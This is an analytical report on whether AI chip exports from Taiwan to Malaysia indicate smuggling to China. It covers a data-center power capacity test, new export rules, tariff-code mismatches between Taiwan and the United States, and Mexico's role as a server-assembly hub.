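The July figures are from JLL, a property consultancy, which expects an eightfold increase to 7,000 MW. According to Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026), the research firm BMI expects Johor's new data centers to need about 30 terawatt-hours a year by 2031, equivalent to a constant draw of about 3,400 MW. That would be 18 percent of Peninsular Malaysia's electricity supply, compared with 6 percent in 2026.

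The plans are much less certain than the current capacity, and an analyst who counted every announced megawatt could explain almost any level of imports. Grid upgrades typically take five to ten years, and BMI thinks grid connections may delay projects more than a shortage of power plants. Forecasters also disagree about how much developers have planned. *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031* (Stan, 2026) cites the research firm Arizton's estimate of a 6,000 MW pipeline for all of Southeast Asia, which is less than JLL's figure for Johor alone. *Kapasiti pusat data Malaysia dijangka melonjak* (Zulkifli, 2026) reports that capacity across Malaysia is expected to rise almost fourfold.

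Companies from several countries own data centers in Malaysia. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have invested there, as have Alibaba and Tencent. Other owners rent out space or computing power. Reuters mentions NTT of Japan, ZDATA of China and Bridge Data Centres, which is backed by the American investment firm Bain Capital. *Courting the "compute neutrals"*, by Seer and Tseng, reports that the Malaysian conglomerate YTL built a large site with the Chinese company GDS and equipped it with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100.

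Many of the newer sites offer colocation, where the operator provides the building, power and cooling while tenants bring their own servers. The companies using the computers may therefore not be the ones named on the buildings. Chai finds that Chinese companies' workloads may rival or exceed American ones once colocation is included. Teoh reports an industry estimate that about half of the 1,400 MW serves the Chinese market. Malaysia does not require data centers to disclose their end users, so this estimate is hard to check.

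### A capacity test

If a country imports more AI chips than its data centers can power, some of the chips must be in storage or have left. A capacity test checks for this in two steps:

- Chips = import value × AI share ÷ cost per chip
- Power = chips × watts per chip × facility overhead

The AI share is the fraction of the import value that comes from AI servers. Cost per chip and watts per chip both include the chip's share of the rest of the server, such as memory, ordinary processors and fans. Facility overhead is the building's total power use divided by the power that reaches the computers. A value of 1.3 means that cooling and electrical losses add 30 percent to the computers' power use.

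The table applies the test to the $6.45 billion of exports that kakashiii111 reported for January to April 2025. The inputs are assumptions chosen to cover both H100 servers and Blackwell servers, which cost more and use more power.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI share | 60% | 85% | 100% |
| Cost per chip, with its share of the server | $50,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| Number of chips | 77,000 | 137,000 | 215,000 |
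| Watts per chip, with its share of the server | 1,300 | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| Facility overhead | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Power needed | 121 MW | 267 MW | 542 MW |

In the middle case, $6.45 billion × 0.85 ÷ $40,000 gives about 137,000 chips, and 137,000 × 1,500 watts × 1.3 gives 267 MW. The high case is an upper limit because it combines the price of an older server with the power use of a newer one. If a country's capacity figure counts only the power available to computers, as property consultants' figures often do, the analyst should leave out the overhead, which lowers the range to 101–387 MW.

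Malaysia's 1,400 MW of data-center capacity in November 2026 consists of what was running in April 2025 plus what opened over the next year and a half, so it is a reasonable ceiling for the space that was available or soon to open when the servers arrived. The imports would have fit in all three cases, needing 9 percent of that capacity in the low case, 19 percent in the middle case and 39 percent in the high case.

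Malaysia had less room for the servers at the time. If a third of the 1,400 MW, or about 470 MW, was running in April 2025, the servers would have needed more than half of that power in the middle case and more than all of it in the high case. The halls also already held other machines, so some of the servers would have had to wait for new buildings. Several were on the way. TrendForce reported that Microsoft expected to open three data centers in Malaysia by the middle of 2025, and that Alibaba's cloud division opened its third there in July.

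A longer period makes the test more demanding, because each new batch of servers needs space in addition to the last one. Including the 2024 exports raises the total to $11.3 billion and the middle case to about 470 MW, which is still under 1,400 MW. But if Taiwan had kept exporting $1.6 billion a month, the average for early 2025, until October 2026, the total would be about $40 billion and the middle case would need 1,670 MW, more than the whole country had. That scenario is hypothetical, and early 2025 may have been unusually busy. Still, a full monthly series to the end of 2026 would test the boom explanation better than the four months that made the headlines.

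Passing the test is weak evidence that the servers stayed in Malaysia. In the middle case, a tenth of the imports would be nearly 14,000 chips, worth about $550 million with their servers. Sending all of them to China would have reduced the power needed in Malaysia by only 27 MW, far less than the gap between the low and middle cases. The test also assumes that the new servers' owners could use any empty racks, but a developer may have promised those racks to another tenant years before.

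### Stockpiling before May 2025

Buyers may have bought some of the servers early. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries. Companies would have had to comply from May 15. A buyer in Malaysia who feared long delays or a refusal had good reason to take delivery before then, and Heim suggested in April that this could explain the shipments. He also said the goods might be in Malaysia only for processing before companies shipped them elsewhere.

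Exports fell between January and February, then tripled in March and rose another 40 percent in April. A rush to beat a deadline would produce roughly this pattern, but so would new data centers due to open in the summer. A rush should be followed by a drop in exports, because buyers have moved later purchases forward, while steady construction should not. In May, however, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, which removed buyers' reason to hurry, so even a sharp fall that summer would be hard to interpret.

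Stockpiling cannot explain the whole increase, because the growth started well before the rule existed. Tom's Hardware dates the first jump to December 2023, shortly after the United States tightened its controls on China, and treats the timing as a sign that chips might be going there. Lawful behavior would explain the timing equally well. A Chinese company that could no longer import Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in Malaysia, so tighter controls would have raised demand for Malaysian data centers even without any smuggling. Cloud companies around the world were also buying far more AI servers at the time.

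If companies did buy early, some servers probably sat in warehouses for months. Those servers would fail a strict capacity test even if they never left the country. They would also have been easier to steal or resell than installed servers, so even innocent stockpiling makes diversion somewhat easier.

### Local use, rental and onward shipment

A server that arrives in Johor from Taiwan adds the same amount to the trade statistics whether an American cloud company runs it for its own customers, a Chinese company rents it, or someone sends it on to another country.

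Local use by non-Chinese companies clearly accounts for part of the total. If half of the country's data-center capacity serves the Chinese market, the rest serves other customers. Besides Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the American company Oracle was investing heavily in Malaysian data centers when shipments surged (Free Malaysia Today, *US to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, Thailand*, 2025).

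Rental to Chinese companies is probably of similar size, and it was generally legal until November 2026. Seer and Tseng describe a *Wall Street Journal* report about Chinese engineers who carried about 4.8 petabytes of training data to Malaysia on storage drives, trained models on rented Nvidia servers and went home. According to Teoh, Nvidia allows this business but requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services.

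Seer and Tseng use the phrase "black compute network" for overseas data centers and supply chains that give Chinese companies access to restricted chips, and treat both server rentals and smuggling cases as evidence of diversion. This makes sense for estimating how much computing power Chinese companies can use. It would mislead someone estimating how many chips reached China, because a server rented in Johor is still in Malaysia, which is a reason to expect fewer missing chips.

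A Chinese colocation tenant that brought its own H100 servers into a Johor data center needed an American license under the 2023 rule based on where a company is headquartered. Without a license, the chips were diverted even though they never left Johor. A capacity test would still count those servers as accounted for. Chai's finding that Chinese companies have large colocation operations is therefore more relevant to export controls than the number of Chinese-owned buildings, though it does not show which chips the tenants brought.

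Chips can also be shipped onward legally, because Malaysia assembles servers as well as using them. According to TrendForce (2025), the Taiwanese contract server maker Wiwynn began mass-producing server racks in Johor in 2023 and added a motherboard line in 2024. The American server maker Super Micro began shipping from a new site there by the end of 2024, with a capacity of up to 5,000 racks a month. In the middle case of the capacity test, about 34,000 AI chips arrived each month. At 32 chips per rack, they would fill fewer than 1,100 racks, about a fifth of Super Micro's stated capacity. Boards that come from Taiwan for assembly and leave in finished servers need hardly any data-center power in Malaysia, so an analyst should subtract them before running the test, but the import figures do not identify them.

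Malaysia's Department of Statistics reported 71.6 billion ringgit of re-exports in April 2026, more than double the amount a year earlier. Re-exports made up 39 percent of all exports and, by subtraction, over three quarters of the year's export growth. The figure covers every kind of product, and it shows that not everything that enters Malaysia stays there. It also counts shipments that were declared to customs. Smuggled goods could be hidden among them, but the total is what one would expect of a country that both assembles and distributes electronics.

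### Malaysia's permit rule

American officials worried about onward shipment before the April 2025 figures came out. In March they asked Malaysia to track Nvidia's chips, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, then the trade minister, said Washington wanted servers to reach the right data centers and "not suddenly move to another ship." By early July the Commerce Department had drafted a rule to restrict AI chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand.

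On July 14, 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits to export high-performance American AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). Companies must notify the trade ministry at least 30 days before shipping and report any reasonable suspicion of misuse. Liu and Hsiao note in *Malaysia's swift crackdown on AI chip exports* that the requirement also applies to transshipment and transit, so it covers chips that only pass through the country.

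The permits apply when chips leave Malaysia. Teoh reports that the country still does not require a license to import them, so the government has no list of arrivals to compare with the permits. A smuggler who declares the chips as something else does not apply for a permit, so the number of permits would be a poor measure of smuggling. The rule is still useful because it gives prosecutors an offense to charge.

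Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, still considered Malaysia a "high-risk transshipment point" that October. Cotton (2025) credited Malaysian officials for their crackdown and asked the Commerce Department to help them screen the owners of new data-center companies. He also proposed a test of software that would report the location of chips in Malaysia. Unlike the import figures, these reports would show whether chips stayed in the country, at least when their owners had not disabled the software.

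### The US license rule of November 2026

On November 19, 2026, the United States began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule exempts shipments whose final recipient or user is a qualifying company with an American headquarters or parent, as long as the exporter reports them. Microsoft can therefore keep equipping its Malaysian data centers without a license, but the Malaysian company YTL cannot.

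The rule also restricts rental. A company now needs a license to supply chips to a data center if it knows that the center will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s reach the threshold. Under the capacity test's assumptions, that is about 1 MW of servers, compared with perhaps 700 MW serving the Chinese market in Malaysia. Data centers that already provide this much computing power must obtain a license within 90 days to continue. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which select what people see on shopping and social media sites.

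Morrison Foerster adds that BIS made "contestable" assertions about the legal status of some earlier data-center projects that Chinese companies used remotely. The legality of some rentals before November 2026 may therefore be disputed, but the rented servers would not be missing even if the rentals were violations.

Financing for new Malaysian data centers slowed before the rule existed. By November 13, after revelations about the cloud company Megaspeed had made new American controls likely, bankers told Teoh that about half the deals had stalled and that they expected delays of up to six months. A month earlier, seven banks had lent the Singapore-based developer DayOne another 15 billion ringgit (about $3.7 billion) for its sites in Johor, according to *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion* (Hsiao, 2026). *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (The Straits Times,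 2026) predicted that the rule would hurt Chinese companies that train models in places like Johor.

Nvidia then told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a November 26 *Financial Times* report summarized in AsiaOne's *Nvidia halts server shipments to Singapore and others* (2026). Dell and Super Micro passed the message on to their customers. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary.

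The halt stopped lawful orders as well as any unlawful ones, so a collapse in Taiwan's exports to Malaysia in December 2026 would not show where the earlier servers went, though some readers will probably conclude that the earlier trade was smuggling. The stalled loans cause a different problem for the capacity test. Some of the buildings that developers expected to open in 2027 will be late, and servers ordered for them may sit in storage or go to other countries.

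### What Malaysia knows about its importers

In mid-November the trade ministry began checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips already brought into the country and, if so, whether the exports were legal. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reported that enforcement agencies would help. The ministry also planned to inform all 117 approved data-center projects of the American requirements once it officially received them, according to *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (Malaysiakini, 2026).

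On December 1, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani asked in parliament how the United States could expect Malaysia to enforce the new controls when "we don't even know who are importing these chips," according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysia had asked Washington for a list of the importing companies, which it could use to track shipments and check that the chips had stayed in the country.

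Johari presumably did not mean that customs had no names, since every import declaration names an importer. But the codes on the declarations do not separate AI servers from other computers, and the importer may be a freight forwarder or distributor whose customer is not listed. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) attributes the difficulty to a lack of proper records on chip customers. Nvidia and the server makers should know many of those customers, because they take the orders and provide the warranties. With the customers' names, Malaysian inspectors could visit the buildings and compare serial numbers with the shipping records. That would be much better evidence of where the servers are than another month of Taiwanese export data.

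## How product codes and shipping dates create gaps in trade between Taiwan and the United States

From January to July 2025, Taiwan recorded $32.7 billion of exports to the United States under HS code 8471.80, which includes the boards that carry AI chips. The United States recorded only $8.8 billion of imports from Taiwan under the same code. A $24 billion gap would have looked like large-scale smuggling in Taiwan's trade with Malaysia, but nobody suspects that servers shipped from Taiwan to American data centers end up in China. This trade can therefore serve as a control case, in which any gap probably has an innocent cause. The main cause seems to be that the two countries file the same boards under different codes, since their totals across the three codes that track AI hardware differ by only about 3 percent.

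### Servers, boards and graphics cards

The three codes roughly separate computer equipment by how complete it is, from processing units (8471.50) to other units that work with a computer (8471.80) to parts and accessories (8473.30). An AI chip can cross a border under any of them, depending on what it is attached to.

A complete server, the simplest case, belongs under 8471.50 because it has a central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor that runs the operating system. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026) applies the same code to Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, both as a finished rack and as separate trays. The rack has 18 trays, each with two CPUs and four AI chips.

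A graphics card has its own processor and memory but works only when plugged into a computer. American officials have long classified such cards as parts. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (1996) put a graphics accelerator board under code 8473.30, and the agency's *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025) uses the same code.

Even so, the code for a card can be disputed. In 2021 the cryptocurrency miner Atlas Power imported Nvidia mining cards from China. They used the same GA100 processor design as the A100, but Nvidia had disabled the display functions. Customs accepted code 8473.30 at the border. When Atlas later sued over tariffs, the government argued for 8543.90, a leftover category for parts of electrical machines, because servers set up only for mining were not freely programmable computers. The trade court rejected that argument in January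 2026, more than four years after the cards were imported. In *Atlas Power LLC v. United States*, Wang (2026) reasoned that Atlas could have installed other software on its servers, and that the cards were useless without a computer.

The hardest case is a multi-chip board such as Nvidia's HGX, which usually holds eight AI chips but no CPU. It cannot run by itself, which suggests it is a part. But under the Harmonized System's notes, a device is a computer "unit" if it is mainly for use with a computer, can connect to the CPU, and exchanges data in a form the computer can use. A board of AI chips arguably meets all three conditions.

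An AI machine's product code can change from that of a part to that of a unit when someone installs its chips. SambaNova, an American AI hardware company, asked how to classify an AI accelerator that it planned to import without its processors and memory. In *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* (2022), U.S. customs officials agreed that the working machine would meet the test for a unit, but they classified the incomplete chassis as a part.

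Taiwan classifies server assemblies without a CPU under 8471.80, according to a footnote in *受惠人工智慧應用需求持續強勁，伺服器產值將續創佳績* (2024), a newsletter on server production from Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs. But in a similar case, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (1999) classified a motherboard without its CPU as a part, under 8473.30. If importers of AI boards follow that precedent, a board that leaves Taiwan as an "other unit" arrives in the United States as a "part." Neither side has much reason to correct the mismatch, because the normal American duty on processing units and parts is zero, and computers and their parts were exempt from most of the new tariffs on Taiwan in 2025.

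The British tax authority, HMRC, has also used the broader reading. Its *Information for ruling 600014854* (2026) puts a plug-in card that captures and plays video under 8471.80. The card isn't a graphics card, but like one it is a circuit board that goes inside a computer, and HMRC still considered it a unit.

The Taiwanese footnote matters because an analyst who searched for AI hardware under "servers" in the island's official figures would have missed most of it. Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs put worldwide server exports at $15.7 billion for the first nine months of 2024. That figure leaves out exports under 8471.80, which totaled $24.9 billion to the United States alone over the same months. For Malaysia, the ministry counted only about $300 million of servers in those nine months, while the blogger kakashiii111 posted a broader total of $4.88 billion for the year.

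### Other codes that can hold AI hardware

Bare processors belong under code 8542.31, along with many other integrated circuits. But most graphics processors leave Taiwan already inside computers, according to Apricitas' economics newsletter article *The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom*. Another possible code is 8543.70, which covers electrical machines with a function of their own. In *Classification of Cryptocurrency Miners* (2020), American customs officials used it for a cryptocurrency-mining machine that came with an Nvidia graphics card. The switches that connect servers have a separate heading.

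Researchers therefore disagree about how much AI trade there is. The World Trade Organization counts roughly 100 product lines, from raw silicon to servers, which make up about 15 percent of world goods trade. The three codes that de Soyres and colleagues use make up about 2 percent. In *Trade in AI-Related Products*, Waugh (2026) used a language model to sort the ten-digit American codes and found that AI-related products were 23 percent of American imports in 2025. A broad list is less likely to miss AI hardware, but it includes so many ordinary goods that even a large diversion would hardly change the total.

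The US government faced the same difficulty when it imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips in January 2026. 葉 and 劉 (2026), in *美國關稅政策與臺灣對美出口分析*, report that the tariff lists all three codes and then identifies the chips by their processing performance and memory bandwidth. An importer has to know those specifications, but published trade statistics do not include them.

### Seven months of trade in two sets of records

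The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* gives monthly figures from both countries under each product code. The tables do not state a unit, but it must be billions of dollars. De Soyres and colleagues put the trade in July 2025 at roughly $13 billion, which is consistent with the tables. The Taiwanese figures for code 8471.50 in 2023 also add up to 7.34, matching the $7.34 billion of server exports to the United States that Taiwan's economics ministry reported for that year.

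The totals for January to July 2025, in billions of dollars, are:

| Code | Taiwan's exports | American imports | Taiwan minus United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50, processing units | 19.1 | 27.6 | −8.5 |
| 8471.80, other units | 32.7 | 8.8 | +23.9 |
| 8473.30, parts and accessories | 9.6 | 23.0 | −13.4 |
| All three | 61.5 | 59.4 | +2.1 |

Almost all of the $23.9 billion that seems to be missing under code 8471.80 appears under the other two codes. Someone who looked only at parts would be misled in the opposite direction, because the United States recorded $13.4 billion more in parts imports from Taiwan than Taiwan recorded in exports to the United States.

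In 2024, Taiwan and the United States each recorded $15.9 billion under 8471.50, the code for processing units, so they agreed about complete servers and differed only over boards and parts. This pattern lasted until April 2025. From May to July, the United States recorded $21.6 billion under that code, while Taiwan recorded $13.5 billion. Nvidia's customers were then moving to rack systems, whose trays contain CPUs. American importers may have declared the trays as processing units while some Taiwanese exporters kept using the codes for boards and parts, though the published figures cannot confirm this. An analyst who assumed that the 2024 pattern would hold would have been wrong by May 2025.

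### Shipping dates

Even with the three codes added, the two countries' figures rarely match in any single month. The table is again in billions of dollars. The last column gives the running gap as a share of Taiwan's exports since January.

| Month in 2025 | Taiwan's exports | American imports | Gap | Running gap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3.7 | 5.1 | −1.4 | −1.4 | −38% |
| February | 7.3 | 5.3 | +2.0 | +0.6 | 6% |
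| March | 7.5 | 6.3 | +1.2 | +1.8 | 10% |
| April | 8.0 | 8.6 | −0.6 | +1.2 | 5% |
| May | 10.0 | 10.6 | −0.6 | +0.6 | 2% |
| June | 11.7 | 10.6 | +1.1 | +1.7 | 4% |
| July | 13.3 | 12.9 | +0.4 | +2.1 | 3% |

In January the American total was 38 percent higher than Taiwan's, and in February Taiwan's was 39 percent higher than the American one. Over the two months combined, the totals differed by 6 percent.

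The Lunar New Year probably explains much of this swing. It fell on January 29 in 2025, so Taiwanese factories closed at the end of January rather than in February, as they had in 2024. *2025年1-3月臺灣出口情勢分析* (2025), a bulletin on Taiwan's trade, shows that total exports grew only 4.4 percent year on year in January, but 31.4 percent in February. Goods that left in late December and early January would all have reached the United States in January, which would explain why American imports that month were higher than Taiwan's exports in either month. Much of what left after the holiday may not have arrived until March.

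Servers should take days to arrive by air, but they take weeks by sea. When the United States raised its tariff on Taiwanese goods on August 7, 2025, it applied the old rate to cargo that was already loaded by then and arrived before October 5. American officials allowed almost two months for the trip, so they evidently expected some shipments to take weeks.

Growing trade also leaves a lasting gap, because more goods are in transit at the end of the period than at the beginning. If the average journey, including customs clearance, takes a quarter of a month and exports are spread evenly, a quarter of July's exports, or $3.3 billion, would arrive in August. A quarter of December's exports, or $1.2 billion, would have arrived in January. The difference is $2.1 billion, which equals the entire remaining gap. The real average is unknown, and the close match may be luck. Still, a delay of about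 a week is enough to explain a 3 percent gap when monthly trade has almost tripled since December.

Companies that rush to import before a tariff increase have a similar effect. Their orders raise both exports and imports, but they also increase the amount of goods in transit at the end of a month. De Soyres and colleagues think such orders explain part of the worldwide surge in early 2025. 葉 and 劉 found little sign of them in American imports of Taiwanese electronics between April and July, when most of these products were exempt.

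### Late paperwork, prices and fiscal quarters

Customs paperwork can arrive later than the goods. American importers, for example, can generally take delivery and file the full entry summary up to ten working days later. If a declaration misses the deadline for a month's statistics, it may appear in the next month or wait for a revision. Revisions to Taiwan's total exports are small. *2024年1-9月臺灣出口情勢分析* (2024), an earlier bulletin in the same series, gives $40.566 billion for September 2024, and the May 2025 edition gives $40.555 billion. All nine months that appear in both editions changed, but none by more than $18 million, or 0.05 percent. Revisions to a single code could be much larger, because moving a shipment from one code to another changes the figures for both codes but not the total.

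The difference between FOB and CIF prices matters less here than in most mirror comparisons. According to 葉 and 劉, the American "customs value" of imports leaves out international freight and insurance, so it is close to what Taiwan measures. An intermediary's markup could still make the American figure higher than Taiwan's if the Taiwanese factory declares the price it charges the intermediary and the American importer declares the price it pays the intermediary. But from January to July 2025, the American figure was lower.

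The same researchers note that American "general imports" include goods in free zones, while "imports for consumption" leave them out until they clear customs. A server may therefore appear in the second series months after it arrived.

Taiwanese servers that arrive through a third country can also raise the American figure, because importers report the country of origin. This may be why, in data from Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs, American figures for complete servers were higher than Taiwan's every year from 2017 to 2023. In 2021, before the chip controls, the United States recorded $4.2 billion and Taiwan $3.1 billion.

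Company accounts can also cover different months from customs data. Nvidia's first fiscal quarter runs roughly from February to April, but someone might compare it with customs data for January to March. Taiwan's exports to the United States under the three codes were $18.5 billion from January to March 2025 and $22.8 billion from February to April, so using the wrong three months would have created a gap of $4.3 billion. Even over the right months, revenue and exports do not match exactly, because Nvidia can book revenue when it delivers chips to a server maker, which then needs time to build the servers and ship them.

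A gap in one code or one month is weak evidence of diversion. An analyst should first add up all the codes the product might fall under, over enough months for ordinary delays to cancel out. The same applies to other pairs of countries, including China and Malaysia, whose records of server trade also conflict.

### A gap that adding up does not remove

The two totals are not always as close as they were in 2025. For 2023, Taiwan recorded $23.7 billion under the three codes and the United States $24.0 billion. For 2024, Taiwan recorded $54.5 billion and the United States $47.6 billion, 13 percent less.

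Almost all of the 2024 gap arose between January and April. From May to December, the two countries' totals were nearly equal, at $36.4 billion and $36.1 billion. The gap was also large in December 2023, when Taiwan recorded more than twice as much as the United States. From that December through April, Taiwan recorded $21.9 billion of exports and the United States recorded $13.1 billion of imports, which leaves $8.8 billion unexplained. At $40,000 per chip, the price assumed in the middle case for Malaysia, that would be 220,000 chips, or about a third of Epoch AI's estimate of all chips diverted through 2025.

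The entire gap is in boards and parts, because the two countries' figures for complete servers (code 8471.50) nearly match in those five months. Shipping delays cannot explain the gap. If the goods had only been late, American imports would have exceeded Taiwan's exports by several billion dollars in the following months, and they did not.

The Federal Reserve data give little support to the idea that the boards went to another country. Mexico's imports under the three codes averaged $1.2 billion a month from December to April, compared with $1.1 billion over the previous five months. Imports by China and Hong Kong fell slightly, from $5.5 billion to $5.3 billion a month, although smuggled boards might never appear in those figures. It seems more likely that American importers declared many of the boards under a fourth code. Someone with access to the full American data could test this by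 looking for a code, such as 8543.70 or 8542.31, under which imports from Taiwan jumped in December 2023 and fell back in May 2024.

This remains a guess until someone finds such a code. But the records of Taiwan and the United States can differ by 13 percent over a whole year, so a similar difference on a more suspicious route, such as the one between Taiwan and Malaysia, would not be good evidence of smuggling by itself.

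### What adding up the codes can hide

Adding up codes also hides some deliberate misdeclaration. Suppose a shipper in Malaysia declares $100 million of AI servers (8471.50) as computer parts (8473.30), and the importer in the next country declares them correctly. The false entry creates opposite gaps under the two codes, which cancel out when the codes are added together.

If only one side used a false code outside the three, the sum would still have a gap. But the records would match under every code if the exporter and importer agreed on the same false description, or if both described the servers correctly and lied only about who would use them.

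For this reason, an analyst should keep the figures for each code as well as the total, and check when a difference began. Taiwanese and US figures for boards have differed in the same direction every year since 2023, as one would expect if exporters and importers follow different conventions. A difference that appeared just after a new export rule, or came from a single exporter, would deserve more attention. It would still not prove anything, since the figures for complete servers also diverged abruptly in May 2025.

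Price is another clue, because computer parts worth thousands of dollars per kilogram are more likely to be AI boards than fans or cables. But published statistics combine too many shipments for outsiders to see the price of each one, so this check is mostly useful to customs officers, who can look at individual declarations and open the crates.

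## Servers assembled in Taiwan and Mexico for American data centers

In the first half of 2026, Mexico imported $28.4 billion of servers from Taiwan and exported $82.9 billion worth, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Picture This* (2026). About 94 percent of its server exports over the previous year went to the United States. Mexico is an assembly hub, but it could be mistaken for a smuggling route because it imports expensive computers, adds little to their value and sends nearly all of them across a land border. Its trade is therefore a useful comparison for Malaysia, where servers also arrive from Taiwan and sometimes leave again.

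### From chip to rack

*Tariff Armageddon?* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, April 2025) traces how Nvidia's chips become servers. TSMC ships the packaged processors to Wistron or Foxconn (Hon Hai), which mount them on boards, such as the eight-chip HGX, and sell the boards back to Nvidia. Nvidia then sells the boards to server makers, which add memory, power supplies and cooling, and install the finished servers in racks.

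| Stage | Companies | Places | Likely HS code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaged chip | TSMC | Taiwan | 8542.31 |
| Multi-chip board | Foxconn, Wistron | Taiwan, Mexico | 8471.80 or 8473.30 |
| Server and rack | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Wiwynn, Super Micro | Taiwan, Mexico, United States | 8471.50 |

The last stage of assembly tends to be near the customer because finished racks are heavy. A rack can weigh more than two tonnes, according to *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers to the United States* (2026), and trucks can carry it north from border cities such as Ciudad Juárez. Parts unloaded in Los Angeles reach Mexico in less than two days. Wages in Mexico are lower than in the United States, and American cloud companies encouraged their Taiwanese suppliers to build there. These companies also wanted to move AI production out of China, according to The Diplomat's *Taiwan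 Is Rewiring North America's AI Hardware Chain* (2025).

Tariffs give companies another reason to send hardware through Mexico. Servers enter the United States from Mexico duty-free if they qualify under the USMCA, their trade agreement with Canada. Atlantic Council's *Mexico can turn USMCA pressure into an industrial opportunity* (2026) explains that assembling parts into a server changes their product code, which is enough to qualify even if every part is Chinese. Patel and colleagues describe a broader exception, under which goods in the three main AI hardware codes qualify wherever they were made. They expected some companies to route components through Mexico to avoid the 32 percent tariff the United States had just announced for Taiwan. The United States soon exempted most Taiwanese computers too, so tariffs alone can't explain Mexico's later growth. But the USMCA exception gave companies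 a lawful reason to send hardware through a third country with little work done there.

### One chip at several borders

Each time a chip crosses a border, its value enters the trade statistics again. Suppose an eight-chip board is worth $250,000 and the finished server is worth $320,000, or $40,000 per chip, as in the middle case for Malaysia. The table leaves out the cheaper parts, which also cross borders.

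| Route | Recorded exports | Chips an analyst would infer |
|---|---|---|
| Server from Taiwan to the United States | $320,000 | 8 |
| Board to Mexico, server to the United States | $570,000 | 14 |
| Board to the United States, then Mexico, server back to the United States | $820,000 | about 20 |

On the third route, American import statistics by themselves count the board twice. Some goods seem to travel this way. México, ¿Cómo Vamos?'s *AI infrastructure is a North American economic security issue* (2026) reports that Mexico receives about a third of American AI-related exports. *Much more than microchips* (Horwich, 2026) reports that the Minneapolis Fed economist Michael Waugh believes part of this trade crosses the border several times.

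If all the servers that Mexico imported from Taiwan in early 2026 went on to the United States, adding Taiwan's exports to Mexico's would count $28.4 billion twice. At the 85 percent AI share from the same middle case, this would add about 600,000 nonexistent chips to the total. Epoch AI's estimate of all diversion through 2025 is only slightly higher, but it is measured in H100-equivalents, in which a newer chip counts as more than one.

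Adding up company revenues also counts the same chip more than once, because a chip on an HGX board contributes to the board maker's revenue, then to Nvidia's, then to the server maker's.

Legal sales to China can also send chips through the United States, because Nvidia's licenses to sell H200s to Chinese customers require an inspection there before shipment. A licensed chip made in Taiwan would therefore appear as an American import and then as an American export to China. If sales begin, the resulting jump in American exports to China will be easy to misread.

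### Mexico's growth, and a trap in the units

Mexico's imports under the three main codes averaged $1.1 billion a month in 2023, $1.6 billion in 2024 and $4.0 billion from May to July 2025, according to the Federal Reserve data. They rose 79 percent between April and May 2025.

The same data set gives quarterly exports without stating a unit. For the second quarter of 2025, it lists Mexico's exports as 4.46 to the United States and 0.98 to other countries. Mexico's imports that quarter were $11.0 billion, so anyone who read the export figures as billions of dollars would conclude that $5.6 billion of AI hardware had entered Mexico and never left.

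The export entries are almost certainly percentages of gross domestic product (GDP). de Soyres and colleagues write that Taiwan's exports to the United States reached roughly 14 percent of its GDP that quarter, and the entry for Taiwan is 13.53. Mexico's GDP is roughly $450 billion a quarter, so its exports were about $24 billion, including $20 billion to the United States. That is consistent with The Rio Times' *Mexico's Computer Exports Surged 145% to $85 Billion in 2025*.

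With the right units, Mexico exported over twice as much as it imported, which reverses the puzzle. Local work cannot account for the difference. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico in Numbers* (2026) cites a UBS estimate that over 95 percent of the inputs in Mexican-made computers and electronics are imported. Many of these inputs must have entered under other codes, such as 8542.32 for memory and 8504.40 for power supplies. Processors for Mexico's board factories may also arrive as bare chips. An analyst who subtracted exports from imports to find how much hardware stayed in Mexico would get a negative number.

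Estimates for the first half of 2026 also conflict. S&P Global Market Intelligence's figures for Mexico's total server exports and the American share imply that Mexico sold about $78 billion of servers to the United States. The Mexican bank Banamex, cited by Mexico News Daily, puts the figure at $60.4 billion. No one has attributed the difference to smuggling. Banamex describes its figure as covering servers for AI data centers, so it may include fewer products.

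Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia may avoid recent tariffs on its AI servers* used an estimate that about 60 percent of Nvidia's servers came through Mexico, but acknowledged that this was Mexico's share of all American server imports in 2024. The share for Nvidia's servers was probably lower. Patel and colleagues found that Taiwan had gained ground in finished servers in 2023 and 2024, which suggests that Mexico was making more ordinary servers and Taiwan more AI servers.

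### Waugh's broader measure

Neel Kashkari, the president of the Minneapolis Fed, kept asking why trade with Mexico had not fallen despite the tariffs, and Waugh's April 2026 study began with that question. Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026) reports that AI hardware was a large part of the answer.

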